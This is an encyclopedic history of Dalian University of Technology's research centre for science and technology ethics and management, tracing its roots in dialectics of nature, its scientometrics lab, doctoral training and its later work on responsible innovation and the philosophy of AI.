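# History of the science and technology ethics research centre at Dalian University of Technology

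## Beginnings in dialectics of nature and philosophy of technology

The Research Centre for Science and Technology Ethics and Science and Technology Management (科技伦理与科技管理研究中心) is part of Dalian University of Technology, an engineering university in Liaoning province in north-east China. The university lists the centre's fields as ethics, management and policy and describes it as a provincial key base, a humanities and social sciences research unit that the Liaoning authorities formally recognise. In Chinese usage, science and technology ethics (科技伦理) covers the ethics of research, of engineering and of technology's effects on society.

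According to Dalian University of Technology's *About Us*, the university began in April 1949 as the School of Engineering of Dalian University and became independent in July 1950. It was then called Dalian Institute of Technology (大连工学院) until March 1988. Zhao Yong, in *校馆弦歌丨大连理工大学校史馆*, a Xinhua report on the university's history museum, writes that the Communist Party founded it to help build the new state's industry. In the 1960s its staff worked on China's first nuclear submarine and designed the country's first modern oil port. The university's philosophers worked alongside engineers and taught engineering students, and their work grew out of dialectics of nature, a Marxist subject unusually well suited to that setting.

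### Dialectics of nature and the engineers

Dialectics of nature (自然辩证法) is named after an unfinished book by Friedrich Engels, who wanted to extend materialist dialectics, the Marxist account of change through the conflict of opposed tendencies, to nature and natural science. According to *自然辩证法学科视域中的工程哲学* (Xu and Lyu, 2024), it became an independent subject in China with the national science plan for 1956 to 1967, which placed it between philosophy and the natural sciences. The planners chose the name "provisionally" because the work directly continued what Engels had begun, according to the wording reproduced in *试论“自然辩证法”课程的转型与建设* (Zhu and Fu, 2014). *从“科学技术哲学”到“科学技术学”* (Zhang Mingguo, 2003) describes the disagreement behind this caution. The draft had referred to philosophical problems in mathematics and natural science, Yu Guangyuan proposed Engels's title instead, and Xu Liangying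 objected. For a while the two names were used together, with one in brackets.

Yu also led the first research group, which the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in June 1956. Liu Baojie (2026), in *中国技术哲学的历史发展与现实理据*, starts the history of Chinese philosophy of technology with the founding of this group. A journal followed in October. Of the 515 papers it published up to 1966, Liu Baojie counts 77 on science and technology and identifies two, both from early 1957, as philosophy of technology proper. In one, Qian Xuesen, the founder of engineering cybernetics (the theory of control in engineered systems), observed that people often solve complicated practical problems by association and guesswork, and asked philosophers to study and learn from these "unscientific" methods. In the other, Chen Changshu, who had training in both Marxist philosophy and engineering,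 urged philosophers to pay as much attention to technology as to fundamental science, since mistakes about design and testing easily cause losses in practice. He also told them to master at least one science or technology first. Wu and Chen (2017), in *A Preliminary Study on Chen Chang-shu's Thought of Scientific and Technological Methodology*, credit Chen Changshu with distinguishing the methods of technology from those of science from the start of his research.

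Two papers in ten years were not enough to establish a field, and the larger push came from Harbin in 1960. On 25 November, Guan Shixu, Hou Zhenbing and Li Ming, working under Li Chang, the president of Harbin Institute of Technology, published an article on "building-block" machine tools in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. They looked for the laws of a machine tool's development in its internal contradictions, much as a Marxist historian would do for a society. The article greatly interested Mao Zedong. The Party journal *Red Flag* reprinted it that year, and in 1961 printed a sequel that the group wrote at Mao's invitation.

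The authors had also taken their work to the first national symposium on dialectics of nature, in Harbin. According to Liu Baojie, participants there resolved to extend the field beyond the philosophical problems of mathematics, physics and chemistry to engineering, agriculture and medicine. Mao's attention can only have helped, but the programme also gave engineers philosophical work they could do, which commentary on quantum mechanics or set theory would not have done.

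Xu and Lyu call this arrangement the "alliance of two disciplines", meaning the humanities and social sciences together with science and technology. They also note that Yu Guangyuan insisted that the subject study "artificial nature", the part of the world that people have made or remade, such as dams and machine tools.

Master's students took a course in dialectics of nature, and doctoral students took one on Marxism and the modern revolution in science and technology. Zhang Mingguo, who worked at a chemical engineering university, thought that without these courses and the right to award degrees, the teachers would hardly have stayed together as a group. Many of them taught at universities of science, engineering, agriculture and medicine. Zhang noted that staff and students at the scientific and engineering universities cared more about science and technology themselves, and their social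 and legal significance, than about the philosophy.

### The change of name

The subject later became philosophy of science and technology (科学技术哲学), a degree subject within philosophy. Xu and Lyu date the change to 1987, while Zhang Mingguo places the discussion in the 1990s. They agree on the resulting name, another compromise, "philosophy of science and technology (dialectics of nature)". The earlier date seems more likely because Liu Baojie lists a 1988 textbook with the new name in its title, though the name could have appeared in a textbook before it was on the official list.

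Liu Dachun (2023), in *The Rise of the Philosophy of Science and Technology in China*, treats the change from dialectics of nature to philosophy of science and technology as growth, because the spread of the older subject created the conditions for the newer one to establish itself. By contrast, Xu and Lyu argue that the two subjects are different because the principles of dialectics of nature belong to Marxist theory as a whole. They also complain that philosophers drifted away from scientists after the renaming.

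Twenty years earlier, Zhang Mingguo had made the more practical complaint that dialectics of nature was a "big bag" into which almost anything about science would go. He listed fifteen groups of fields in it, including the ethics of science and of technology and the management of science. He argued that this was too much for a branch of philosophy to hold comfortably, and that its teachers were already dividing into philosophical, sociological and managerial camps. Later events partly support him. Zhang and Yao record in *当代中国 STS 理论进路及自主构建范式研究* that studies of science, technology and society, which grew up inside dialectics of nature, have since moved to the history of science and technology. This background helps explain why the Dalian centre's long title combines ethics and management, since both had been part of dialectics of nature.

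Philosophy of technology had meanwhile acquired its own programme. In 1983 Chen Changshu defined it as the study of the general laws of transforming nature and set out eight groups of problems for it, ranging from the economic and social limits on technical progress to the social position of engineers. The first national conference on the philosophy of technology was held at Chengdu University of Science and Technology in November 1985, and participants decided to form a specialist group within the national society for dialectics of nature. Liu Baojie dates the field's institutional beginnings to this meeting.

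### The subject reaches Dalian

The early evidence for Dalian is poor. Dalian University of Technology's *About Faculty* traces the School of Humanities, which now has a philosophy department, back to a Politics Office of 1950. Since dialectics of nature was also a political course, that office is the most likely place where it was first taught. The university names no early teacher and gives no year for a first course. Master's students were probably studying the subject by April 1986, when the university's graduate school opened, but this is an inference from the national pattern.

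Research is a little easier to date because it can be traced through the career of Liu Zeyuan, the central figure in Dalian's early philosophy of technology. *A Chinese professor's academic career rhythm* (Liang, Zhong and Chen, 2021) reports that he died in February 2020 at the age of 80. *“领域—时间”视角下刘则渊科学学思想与贡献* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reviews forty years of his papers, which puts the beginning at about 1980. It credits him with pioneering work in the philosophy of technology, science and technology ethics, scientometrics (the measurement of science through publications and citations) and the management of innovation. The review focuses on his science of science, the study of how science works as a social and economic activity, but it also shows that he worked on both ethics and management, which the centre would later combine in its name.

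The first firmly dated product is *Principles and Methods of Technological Development* (技术开发原理与方法), a book that Lin Kangyi, Liu Zeyuan and Wang Haishan published in 1987 with the press of what was then Dalian Institute of Technology. Liu Baojie discusses it together with *Methods of Engineering Technology* (工程技术方法), which Wu Mingtai and two co-authors had published in Shenyang in 1985. He writes that together the two books set out methods for the whole course of a technology: research and development, forecasting, invention, testing and transfer to users.

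The manual can be counted as philosophy because most of its topics fit the list of questions Chen Changshu drew up in 1983. Chen had asked on what principles one can assess and forecast technologies, how a technical trial differs from a scientific experiment, how invention relates to discovery, and how developing a technology relates to spreading it. The writers in Dalian and Shenyang turned such questions into procedures. Liu Baojie calls this the start of an applied line of research because it brought philosophical reflection into engineering work, whereas earlier writers had mostly asked what technology is and how it develops. In his view, it departed both from a purely speculative Western tradition and from Soviet technological determinism, the doctrine that technology drives social change by its own logic.

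The contrast with the West is exaggerated. In the same article, Liu Baojie reports that Chinese scholars were then importing analytic and empirical methods from European and American philosophy of technology, so the Western tradition cannot have been entirely speculative. The Shenyang book also came out two years before the Dalian one, so Dalian can fairly claim to have helped start the applied line but has a weaker claim to have started it alone.

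### The Northeast School

Philosophers of technology in northeast China came to describe themselves as the Northeast School (东北学派), which comprises the research groups at Northeastern University in Shenyang, Harbin Institute of Technology and Dalian University of Technology. Liu Baojie names five leaders of the school: Chen Changshu, Yuan Deyu, Guan Shixu, Liu Zeyuan and Chen Fan.

The school's doctrine, as he sets it out, starts from artificial nature and examines two relations. People remake the natural world through technology, and in doing so they enter into relations with one another as inventors, firms, workers and users. The two meet most visibly in technological innovation, because a new device has to work and also find a place in an economy. The school therefore made innovation its central theme. This was timely in the 1980s and 1990s, when Chinese industry was importing foreign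 technology and refitting its factories.

Much of this description comes from Liu Zeyuan himself. His essay on the Northeast School appeared in a yearbook of the philosophy of technology for 2001, which he edited with Wang Xukun and which Dalian's own press published in 2002. Liu Baojie, an outsider to the group who works at Qufu Normal University in Shandong, takes both the label and the account of the school's approach from that essay. He also holds that a distinctive research paradigm decides whether a school exists, and his main source for the Northeast School's paradigm is one of its five leaders. Liu Zeyuan may well have been right, but his essay was partly an attempt to found the school by setting out what three groups of colleagues had in common.

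Artificial nature is a poor test of how much the north-eastern group had in common, because the idea was not peculiar to the region. Yu Guangyuan had urged it on the whole field, and Xu and Lyu regard it as the basic mark of dialectics of nature in China. Innovation is a better test, and its prominence can be counted in the titles of Northeastern University's doctoral book series, which Liu Baojie lists in full. Five of the ten titles in the first set, published between 2001 and 2003, contain the words "technological innovation", compared with two of thirty-six in the four later sets. The later books dealt with alienation, with John Dewey, Andrew Feenberg and other foreign thinkers, and in three cases with ethics (the ethical regulation of modern technology, the ethics of high technology, and engineering ethics in the United States). If innovation was the group's shared doctrine, it united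 them for about a decade.

Some of the school's members did hold its creed firmly. In *技术哲学研究的定位及关键*, Xia Baohua (2004) took a position close to it, arguing that philosophy of technology should become a theory of how people transform nature, within Marx's philosophy of practice, with innovation as its key content. Xia had published in the first set of the series but was teaching in Nanjing by 2004, so people who had learnt the creed had taken it beyond the three universities.

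The network is easier to document than the doctrine. It had recognised leaders, a bulletin and a yearbook, and a doctoral programme to train successors. It was also weighted towards Northeastern University, the source of both books that Liu Baojie treats as its landmarks, Chen Fan's on the socialisation of technology (1995) and Chen Changshu's *Introduction to the Philosophy of Technology* (1999). Northeastern University's *Reaearch Center for Science Technology and Society* (2019), a short institutional profile, mentions neither Harbin nor Dalian. "School" is probably too strong a word for all three universities together, but it fits Northeastern in the 1990s well enough, with Dalian as an ally that had its own applied focus and supplied the group's description of itself.

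### Dalian and Northeastern University

Work in the field began earlier at Northeastern University, where Chen Changshu and Yuan Deyu founded an institute of dialectics of nature in 1978 and an institute of technology and society in 1984. They drew on Japanese research on technology to develop their own approach. Doctoral training in the field dates from 1993. Liu Baojie describes a doctoral programme devoted mainly to the philosophy of technology, with the sociology of technology included, while Northeastern University describes a doctoral specialism in science, technology and society, based on its programme in the philosophy of science and technology. The two descriptions differ only in their labels, which shows that people still drew the boundaries between these subjects loosely.

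The clearest personal tie to Dalian is Wang Qian, born in Shenyang in 1950. His book on the cultural constraints on technological modernisation (技术现代化的文化制约) came out in 2002 in the first set of Northeastern's doctoral series. Wang became a professor of philosophy at Dalian, where he continued to write about Northeastern's founder, Chen Changshu. Wang (2016), *On the Features and Values of Chen Changshus Thought*, traced Chen's philosophy to Marx's practical materialism, elements of modern Western philosophy of technology and China's own experience of technical development. In Wang's reading, Chen cared less about analysing the concept and structure of technology than about its function and value, and looked for the organic connections between the parts of technical activity. Wang's own approach, organismic philosophy, also centres on such connections.

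## The centre's founding, doctoral training and place in the university

The public record does not show when the centre opened, who first led it or what programme paid for it. Dalian University of Technology describes the centre's fields, titles and leaders, but names no earlier director and does not say when the centre was approved as a provincial key base. The centre draws its people from older parts of the university, which are easier to date.

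Two comparable centres began with national support. Northeastern University opened its research centre for science, technology and society in 2004, and the Ministry of Education approved it as an "innovation base". Southeast University in Nanjing had an innovation base for "science and technology ethics and art" under Project 985, a state programme that gave leading universities extra money. Dalian was also in Project 985, so its centre could have started this way, but the university mentions no such base.

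The centre's name is a better clue, because its second half, "science and technology management", matches the name of an older unit at Dalian, the Institute of Science of Science and S&T Management. Most likely the university joined people working on ethics to this existing institute. The older name was still in use in 2018, when Wang Xianwen, now the centre's deputy director, published a study of open-access journals. Dalian University of Technology's listing for the study gives the institute as his address.

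### Provincial and university titles

The Liaoning education department decides which university units become key bases. Liaoning University's published list of its provincial titles shows that the department approved four bases there on 25 April 2005 and a fifth on 7 April 2009. Dalian may have received its title in one of these rounds or in another. The list gives each base's head and host school, but no funding amounts. Recognition gives a unit official standing and presumably strengthens its applications for provincial grants, but how much Dalian gained from it is unclear.

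Such titles are also fairly common. Liaoning University lists 41, granted by bodies that include the provincial women's federation and the Party's discipline commission.

The centre's second provincial title is "science and technology innovation development think-tank base". Liaoning University's digital economy institute received an almost identical title from the provincial science and technology department on 28 June 2022, so Dalian's probably came from the same department, which would suit a centre that studies science policy. Most of the other think tanks on the list received their titles from other bodies, mainly the education department and the committee that advises the provincial Party and government on decisions.

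The centre also serves as a platform for strengthening science and technology ethics as a discipline. This is part of the university's "new round" of work under Double First-Class, the national programme that helps selected universities and disciplines reach world standing. The platform's name includes ethics but not management, which suggests that the university now regards ethics as the one of the two to build up. That is notable for an engineering university. In 2021, according to the university, 45 of the 80 majors that admitted undergraduates were in engineering and one was in philosophy.

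### Liu Zeyuan and the science of science

The management half dates from the 1980s. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Growing with collaboration* how the Institute of Science of Science and S&T Management grew out of the university's specialty in dialectics of nature. Theirs is an insider's account, since they belonged to the institute's laboratory and wrote partly in memory of Liu Zeyuan.

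The institute's research was at first mostly qualitative, covering the philosophy of science and technology and the sociology and history of science. Liu came to believe that this could not meet practical needs. He thought that a philosopher who views science only through a simplified ideal model ends up judging reality by the theory. He wanted more management science and measurement, so that people who run research could use the results. He was following the engineer Qian Xuesen, who in 1979 proposed studying modern science and technology as a system.

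Liu found his method in *Reference News*, which reported on 10 April 2004 that American scientists were mapping the structure of research fields by analysing links in the scientific literature. On 25 September 2005 he founded the WISE Lab within the institute with Hildrun Kretschmer, a scientometrician based in Germany with whom he had worked since 2000. WISE stands for webometrics, informetrics, scientometrics and econometrics.

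The laboratory's researchers analyse publications and patents by counting citations, keywords that occur together, co-authorships and patents' links to earlier patents. To make a "knowledge map", they feed these links into software that draws papers or keywords as points and groups closely connected ones into clusters, each representing a topic. By May 2020 the laboratory had produced 1,240 papers and 15 books.

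This work hardly touches on ethics. Chen and colleagues applied the mapping method to 1,107 of the laboratory's own papers, and the software sorted 160 recurring keywords into six topics: knowledge mapping, visual analysis, scientometrics, patent measurement, information retrieval and innovation management. The lack of an ethics topic suggests that the two halves of the centre did not share much research.

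The two sides share a centre in large part because of their common origin in dialectics of nature and the influence of Liu, who worked on both. There is also an intellectual case for the arrangement. In *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, Wang Shuo of Tsinghua University argues that traditional research on norms gives poor guidance to people who govern technology, and calls for more questionnaires, case studies, data analysis and simulated experiments. Dalian's science-of-science group already had some of the skills this requires.

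At least one Dalian researcher has worked on both research mapping and ethics. Liu Shengbo, who took his doctorate at the university, co-wrote a much-cited WISE Lab map of regenerative medicine research in 2012. His staff page lists a questionnaire study of ethical awareness among science and engineering students, published in a 2017 volume of *Studies in Science of Science*. A joint centre ought to make such work easier, but one survey is a modest result.

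### A citation study worked through

Chen and colleagues also studied how soon other researchers stop citing the laboratory's papers. They started with 971 journal papers indexed in CNKI, the largest Chinese database of academic literature, or in the international Web of Science. By May 2020 these papers had 15,944 citations, and 64 of the papers (6.6 per cent) accounted for 57 per cent of the total.

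For the ageing analysis they took 451 papers published between 2005 and 2012 and followed each for nine years. They calculated a relative citation frequency for every paper in every year:

relative frequency in year *j* = citations in year *j* ÷ citations in all nine years

A paper with 50 citations over nine years, ten of them in the fourth year, scores 0.2 for that year, as does a paper with five citations, one of them in the fourth year. Dividing each year's citations by the paper's total shows when papers were cited, regardless of how often. The researchers then sorted the papers into groups by score, took the median of each group and weighted it by the group's share of papers, which gave one curve for each period.

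Citations to the laboratory's papers generally peaked three to five years after publication, but citations to papers with more than 40 peaked after six to eight years. Earlier research had put the peak for chemistry, engineering and the social sciences at four to six years, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the most-cited papers continue to be cited for an unusually long time.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is uneven. A paper still cited in its eighth year is more likely to pass 40 citations, so selecting papers by total citations favours late peaks. The figures for other fields cover journal papers in general, not just highly cited ones. A fairer test would compare all of the laboratory's papers with all papers elsewhere, and by that test Dalian's peak comes slightly early.

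Citations to papers on the method of knowledge mapping were still rising, while several applied studies were being cited less. The most-cited paper, with 1,954 citations, was an analysis by Xu Guoquan, Liu Zeyuan and Jiang Zhaohua of the causes of China's carbon emissions from 1995 to 2004.

To assess Liu's place in the group, Chen and colleagues also measured how closely the laboratory's co-authors were connected, on a scale from 0 (no co-authorships) to 1 (every member has written with every other). The network scored 0.351. Leaving Liu out changed the score by 0.031, the largest change for any member, but leaving out the next person changed it by 0.029. Liu was the most important link by only a narrow margin, which was encouraging for the laboratory because it had just lost him.

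### Doctoral training

Dalian trained doctoral students on both sides of the centre's work. On the management side, Chen and colleagues report that Liu founded China's first doctoral programme in science of science and science and technology management in 2002. The claim that it was the first is the laboratory's own. It does not conflict with Northeastern's earlier doctoral training, which was in the philosophy of technology.

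The earliest firm evidence of doctoral training in philosophy at Dalian comes from a Fudan University staff profile, *Wang Guoyu*. According to the profile, Wang took her doctorate in Dalian's philosophy department between 2005 and 2007, in a joint arrangement with the University of Stuttgart. Dalian was therefore training doctoral students in philosophy by 2005, though the year it gained the right to do so remains unknown.

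Wang Guoyu joined Dalian as an associate professor in 2002 and became a full professor in December 2007 and a doctoral supervisor in June 2008. She also directed the university's centre for German philosophy of technology, and from 2009 to 2012 she ran a national project on the theory and social mechanisms of German technology ethics. She has held a chair at Fudan since 2016 and now directs an institute of technology ethics there, so some of the expertise Dalian built up in the field has moved to Shanghai.

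Dalian University of Technology's degree rules of July 2008 allowed doctorates in the broad categories of philosophy, law, science, engineering and management. Before a preliminary defence, a doctoral student in the humanities or management had to publish at least two papers in approved core journals and a third in a foreign-language journal or conference. One article in a designated leading journal could replace all three. The student had to be first author, or second author after the supervisor.

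The thesis then went to five outside reviewers, two of whom the graduate school picked at random for blind review. A committee of five to seven voted on it by secret ballot, and the candidate needed two-thirds of the votes. These requirements were demanding for a philosopher because they were similar to those in the laboratory sciences. They also encouraged students to publish with their supervisors. About 92 per cent of the WISE Lab's papers have more than one author, mostly teachers writing with students, although joint papers are normal in scientometrics anyway.

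One doctoral student on the philosophical side, Lu Wenlong, came to Dalian with degrees in law and public administration. Around 2012 he was writing a dissertation on anomie, the breakdown of shared norms, in the ethical conduct of people who work with technology. He and Wen Chengwei had published a paper on levels of technology ethics in 2010, and they wrote a chapter on cultivating ethical awareness for *The General Theory of Ethics of Technology*, which Wang Qian edited in 2011. Dalian's philosophers were by then writing about professional conduct and education as well as the nature of technology.

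### One centre, several schools

For some years the Faculty of Humanities and Social Sciences housed both the philosophers and the science-of-science group. The faculty was broad, and Dalian University of Technology's staff list, *Faculty of Humanities and Social Sciences*, includes a professor of science and technology management as well as specialists in advertising and ancient Chinese literature. The faculty's School of Humanities has had its present name since 2010. It has a postdoctoral research station in philosophy and one doctoral programme.

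The two groups now belong to different schools. In November 2021, Li and colleagues still placed the institute and the WISE Lab in the faculty. Undated staff pages that look more recent list Chen Yue and Lin Deming, both of the WISE Lab, in the School of Public Administration. Yu Xue, who took her doctorate at Dalian and supervises doctoral students in philosophy of science and technology, is in the School of Humanities. The university probably moved the science-of-science staff after 2021, but it could have done so earlier, since academics often keep an old address on their papers.

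Other Dalian graduates, including Yan Ping and Professor Hong Xiaonan, work in the School of Marxism. Yan wrote *Development of Ethics Education in Science and Technology in Technical Universities* (2019) with Wang Qian, and her research page still lists dialectics of nature first among her fields. Hong's *Peer Review and Research Ethics* uses the science ministry's guide to research integrity as its example. It is unclear whether either formally belongs to the centre, but their work shows that the study of ethics at Dalian extends beyond the School of Humanities.

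The centre's leadership reflects this division. Its director, Li Lun, is dean of the School of Humanities and has long worked on ethics. He wrote a report on a national symposium about new problems in science and technology ethics, held from 24 to 27 September 2005, the same week that Liu and Kretschmer founded the WISE Lab. The deputy director, Wang Xianwen, is a scientometrician who has studied open access and research collaboration between China and the European Union.

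The centre presents itself to the public mainly as an ethics centre, and its account on the messaging service WeChat is called "science and technology ethics" (科技伦理). However, its website lists 230 papers, and all ten on the last page are scientometric, with subjects such as patent citations, research collaboration and visits to online articles. The site also lists *Growing with collaboration*, the WISE Lab's history of itself, among the centre's results.

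The list is not a reliable guide to when the centre did its work. It dates papers from conferences of 2012 and 2016 to 2022, perhaps because someone entered them in the database that year, so a count by year would show a false burst of activity in 2022. It also lists a paper on wind-motor patents under Yang Zhongkai's name, as a contribution to a technology management symposium. The site's separate record of the same title lists it under Chen Yue, Zhang Liwei and Liu Zeyuan, in a 2017 journal issue.

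## From responsible innovation to artificial intelligence and digital ethics

In October 2012 Dalian University of Technology hosted a two-day conference on responsible innovation, the practice of considering a technology's ethical and social effects while engineers are still developing it. The partners were 3TU, the joint ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities at Delft, Eindhoven and Twente, and 5TU, a group of five Chinese technical universities including Dalian. *“负责任创新”的伦理探索*, a review of the meeting, appeared in February 2013.

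Wang Shuo traces responsible innovation to Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme, and lists its six concerns as public participation, open access, gender equality, science education, ethics and governance. Horizon 2020 began in 2014, so Dalian took up the subject early. Dalian's links with Dutch researchers also continued, and in 2019 Wang Qian and Philip Brey of Twente published a book on the theory and practice of responsible innovation.

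### Case studies close to home

Dalian's researchers first applied the idea of responsible innovation to their own city. In *大连港负责任创新模式研究*, Yan, Liu and Zhang (2015) examined how far the recent development of Dalian's port fitted the idea, looking at the port's effect on the environment and at how its technical innovation related to its social responsibilities. Their main case was an "accident pool", a basin that holds contaminated liquid after an accident, and they ended with a preliminary comparison with Rotterdam. They found that many of the port's practices and rules were consistent with responsible innovation. However, they applied the idea in retrospect, and a search for responsible practices in any large port would probably find some.

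*Chinese Road to Responsible Innovation* (Yan and Ravesteijn, 2019) uses two news items from 2013, one about building a green port and the other about the port's plans for an Arctic sea route, to argue that Dalian was developing its own version of responsible innovation to suit Chinese conditions. This is plausible, but it makes claims of responsible innovation harder to test. If a port may depart from the Western concept wherever local needs differ, critics need another standard for deciding when it has acted irresponsibly. The Arctic route would be a good test case for such a standard, since it would bring more ships into a fragile sea.

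The other local case was Dalian's high-tech zone, which Wang Qian examined in a 2015 study with Yu Jing and Liu Shengbo, who had also worked on research mapping. *Research on the evaluation indicator system of responsible innovation*, by three members of the School of Humanities, set out a way to score companies on responsible innovation. The researchers chose indicators under three headings (product design, production, and evaluation and supervision) and weighted them by the analytic hierarchy process, in which judges compare criteria two at a time.

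Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judges think design matters twice as much as production and four times as much as supervision, and production twice as much as supervision. The weights are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A company that scores 80 for design, 70 for production and 50 for supervision gets

(4 × 80 + 2 × 70 + 1 × 50) ÷ 7 ≈ 73.

Real judgements seldom fit together so neatly, so the method includes a check on their consistency.

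The researchers scored two companies in the zone, found achievements and problems in both, and concluded that the system was reasonable and accurate. Two companies are enough to show that people can use the system, but testing its accuracy would require separate evidence of how the companies behaved, such as accident records or customers' complaints, to check whether a higher score means a more responsible firm.

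Wang Qian and Yan Ping also studied teaching. Their *Development of Ethics Education in Science and Technology*, a commentary on an article about a new university of technology, describes how the 5TU universities teach ethics and compares the Chinese situation with South Africa's. Teachers at the five universities use practical cases, traditional Chinese thought and foreign teaching methods to help students solve real problems. Their guiding principle is the "unity of knowledge and behaviour", an idea of the Ming philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that a person who truly knows what is right also does it. This is a demanding standard for a university course, because exams can test whether students know a code of conduct, but whether they follow it would only become clear in their later work.

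### Can a machine think with the heart?

Wang Qian believes that students act on the ethics they learn in class only when they take it in "with the heart" (用心). His organismic philosophy treats people, machines and society as parts of organic relations, and the phrase is central to how he applies this philosophy to artificial intelligence. He and his co-authors had already applied it to artefacts and human enhancement, and he and Yu Xue had used it to study relations between people and machines. He then wrote a paper with Zhang Yuanyuan whose title asks whether AI will one day think with the heart. The university lists the paper under 2021, but the journal's volume number corresponds to 2020.

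Wang Qian (2023), in *The Contemporary Cognitive Value of Differentiating Between “Heart” and “Brain”*, answers no. He first points out that Chinese speakers tell a child to study "with the heart" without meaning the organ. Wang Yangming had written that the heart "is not a lump of flesh" but wherever there is awareness. Modern translators then blurred the word's meaning. Japanese scholars rendered "idealism" as "heart-only theory" (唯心论), and psychology became the study of the heart's principles (心理学). Wang Qian thinks that these imported subjects come from what Chinese speakers call "using the brain" (动脑), and that people have since stopped noticing the difference between heart and brain.

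He then links the two expressions to brain science. Using the brain means reasoning by rules, which he assigns mainly to the left hemisphere. Using the heart means grasping a situation as a whole, flexibly and through direct experience. He assigns this mainly to the right hemisphere and the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion and in sensations from inside the body. He supports the distinction between the hemispheres with Roger Sperry's work on patients whose hemispheres had been surgically separated.

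In heart-thinking, a person forms an "image" (象) of a thing by comparing it with others, uses the image to express a meaning, and lets go of the image once the meaning is clear. Knowledge, feeling and will work together throughout, so the heart is a moral agent as well as a thinking one. Chinese speakers call a cruel person "black-hearted", but they don't describe the brain in this way.

Wang goes on to describe AI as an artificial form of using the brain. The Turing test and John Searle's Chinese room, two well-known thought experiments about machine intelligence, both concern language, which he counts as a brain ability. A machine may imitate emotions and decisions to some extent, but it lacks a person's whole bodily experience and the culture built up over generations. He concludes that it will have no intuition, inspiration or conscience.

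Wang admits that heart-thinking is imprecise and neglects detail, and he wants people to combine it with thinking with the brain. His best example of using the brain alone is a community office whose officials followed a rule without thinking about the man involved, and told him to appear in person for his disability certificate although he was in a vegetative state.

The weakest part of the argument is the brain science. The hemispheres do specialise, most clearly in language, but both take part in almost any complicated task. Wang allows that each supports the other, yet his division is much too neat. *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) equates AI with Daniel Kahneman's slow, deliberate "System 2" and the heart with his fast "System 1". But System 1 includes seeing at a glance that a face is angry, and neural networks are good at this sort of pattern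 recognition. Both articles quote a 2016 remark that computers make the best left brain but have never developed a right one, though generative models have since learnt to paint, compose and write verse.

A deeper objection applies even if Wang's division of the brain is correct. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma argue that AI's present bottlenecks can in principle be overcome. They rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, and on multiple realisability, the claim that different materials can play the same role. If heart-thinking is a function of the right hemisphere and limbic system, then silicon could in principle perform it too. However, Wang and Ma also argue that general AI of the ChatGPT type is impossible in principle.

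Wang Qian does not answer them directly, but his account of the heart suggests a reply. He holds that the heart depends on a living body, a place in society and a long cultural inheritance, so an engineer would have to reproduce all of these as well as a brain. This makes the imitation harder but does not show that it is impossible. Machines can have bodies with sensors, and language models already learn from a large part of what people have written down. Wang needs to identify something in the heart that no machine could acquire. Appealing to conscience is not enough, because whether a machine could have a conscience is the point in dispute.

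The Chinese tradition does not settle the matter either. In CGTN's *Chinese philosophy aligns well with development of AI* (2023), Song-Chun Zhu, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, draws on Wang Yangming to argue that the future of AI depends on building a heart for the machine, meaning a system of values without which it would not know what to do. Hou's survey of Chinese AI ethics, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (2022), describes a similar split among scholars of Chinese thought. Fu Changzhen holds that robots lack the empathy on which moral responsibility rests. Peng Guoxiang starts from the old doctrine that all things form one body and argues that a conscious AI might be a friend. Peng's view seems at least as organismic as Wang's, in which the machine remains a tool.

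Wang and Zhang are more convincing on what AI should do than on what it can do. They take up Cook Ding, the butcher in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen with such skill that the work nourishes his own life. If someone invented a "smart knife" that could see through the animal and cut faster and more cleanly than he can, it would be better at carving. But it would be expensive to build and repair, it would use energy, and farmers would have to send their oxen to a central plant and bring the meat back. The cook would also lose work that kept him healthy. For Wang and Zhang, the "small Way" covers only the worker, the tool and the ox. The "great Way" also includes society, nature, morality and health, and they think it should govern technique.

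Much of this depends on the knife's price. If it became cheap, the only remaining reason against it would be the value of the work, and few people in a modern slaughterhouse enjoy their work as Cook Ding did. Still, the example shows how an organismic philosopher would assess a product, starting with its effects on the task and then considering its wider effects.

Using this method, Wang and Zhang would also be suspicious of an AI service that earns its maker large profits but that users find no safer or more convenient, and that requires them to keep handing over personal information and waiving their right to complain. They recommend assessing AI before development, reviewing its ethics during development and reconsidering it periodically afterwards. They name responsible innovation as a model for the initial assessment.

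### The turn to digital ethics

Before turning to AI, Li Lun, the centre's director, worked on free software, which anyone may use, study and change. In 2005 he was a professor at Hunan Normal University. According to his report on that year's symposium, he asked how a movement as idealistic as free software could arise when science was becoming more commercial. He answered that programmers were trying to revive the ethics of science, with its habit of sharing results, and that their example had encouraged scientists to challenge secrecy and strong intellectual property rights.

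The year Li moved to Dalian is not on record, but he was a professor there when he launched a book series in Haikou on the ethics of the internet, big data and AI. Dalian University of Technology's *Internet、Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Release Conference* is undated. The launch probably took place after the national AI plan of July 2017, because one speaker said that AI had become part of national strategy, and before February 2020, when Liu Zeyuan, an adviser, died. Another adviser, Tang Kailin, had headed Li's institute in Hunan.

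The series includes essay collections and monographs, and is also meant to propose ways of governing the new technologies. The university calls it the first comprehensive academic series of its kind. Independent evidence of its influence is harder to find. Hou's survey of notable Chinese work from July 2017 to January 2021 discusses neither Li nor Wang Qian, though it is not meant to be complete.

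Li also led a major national project on ethical limits to commercial and other uses of big data. Its project number suggests that it dates from 2017. The project supported *Beyond “Reverse Adaptation”* (Li and Liu, 2025), an essay on how people adjust themselves to algorithms. For example, a listener might let a service choose songs to suit her taste and, after some years, come to prefer the songs it can easily supply. Li and Liu argue that algorithms hide people's original wishes, weaken cultural invention and leave people unable to connect with one another. They recommend reflection and a life of "harmonious resonance", which is a worthy aim but offers programmers and regulators little practical guidance.

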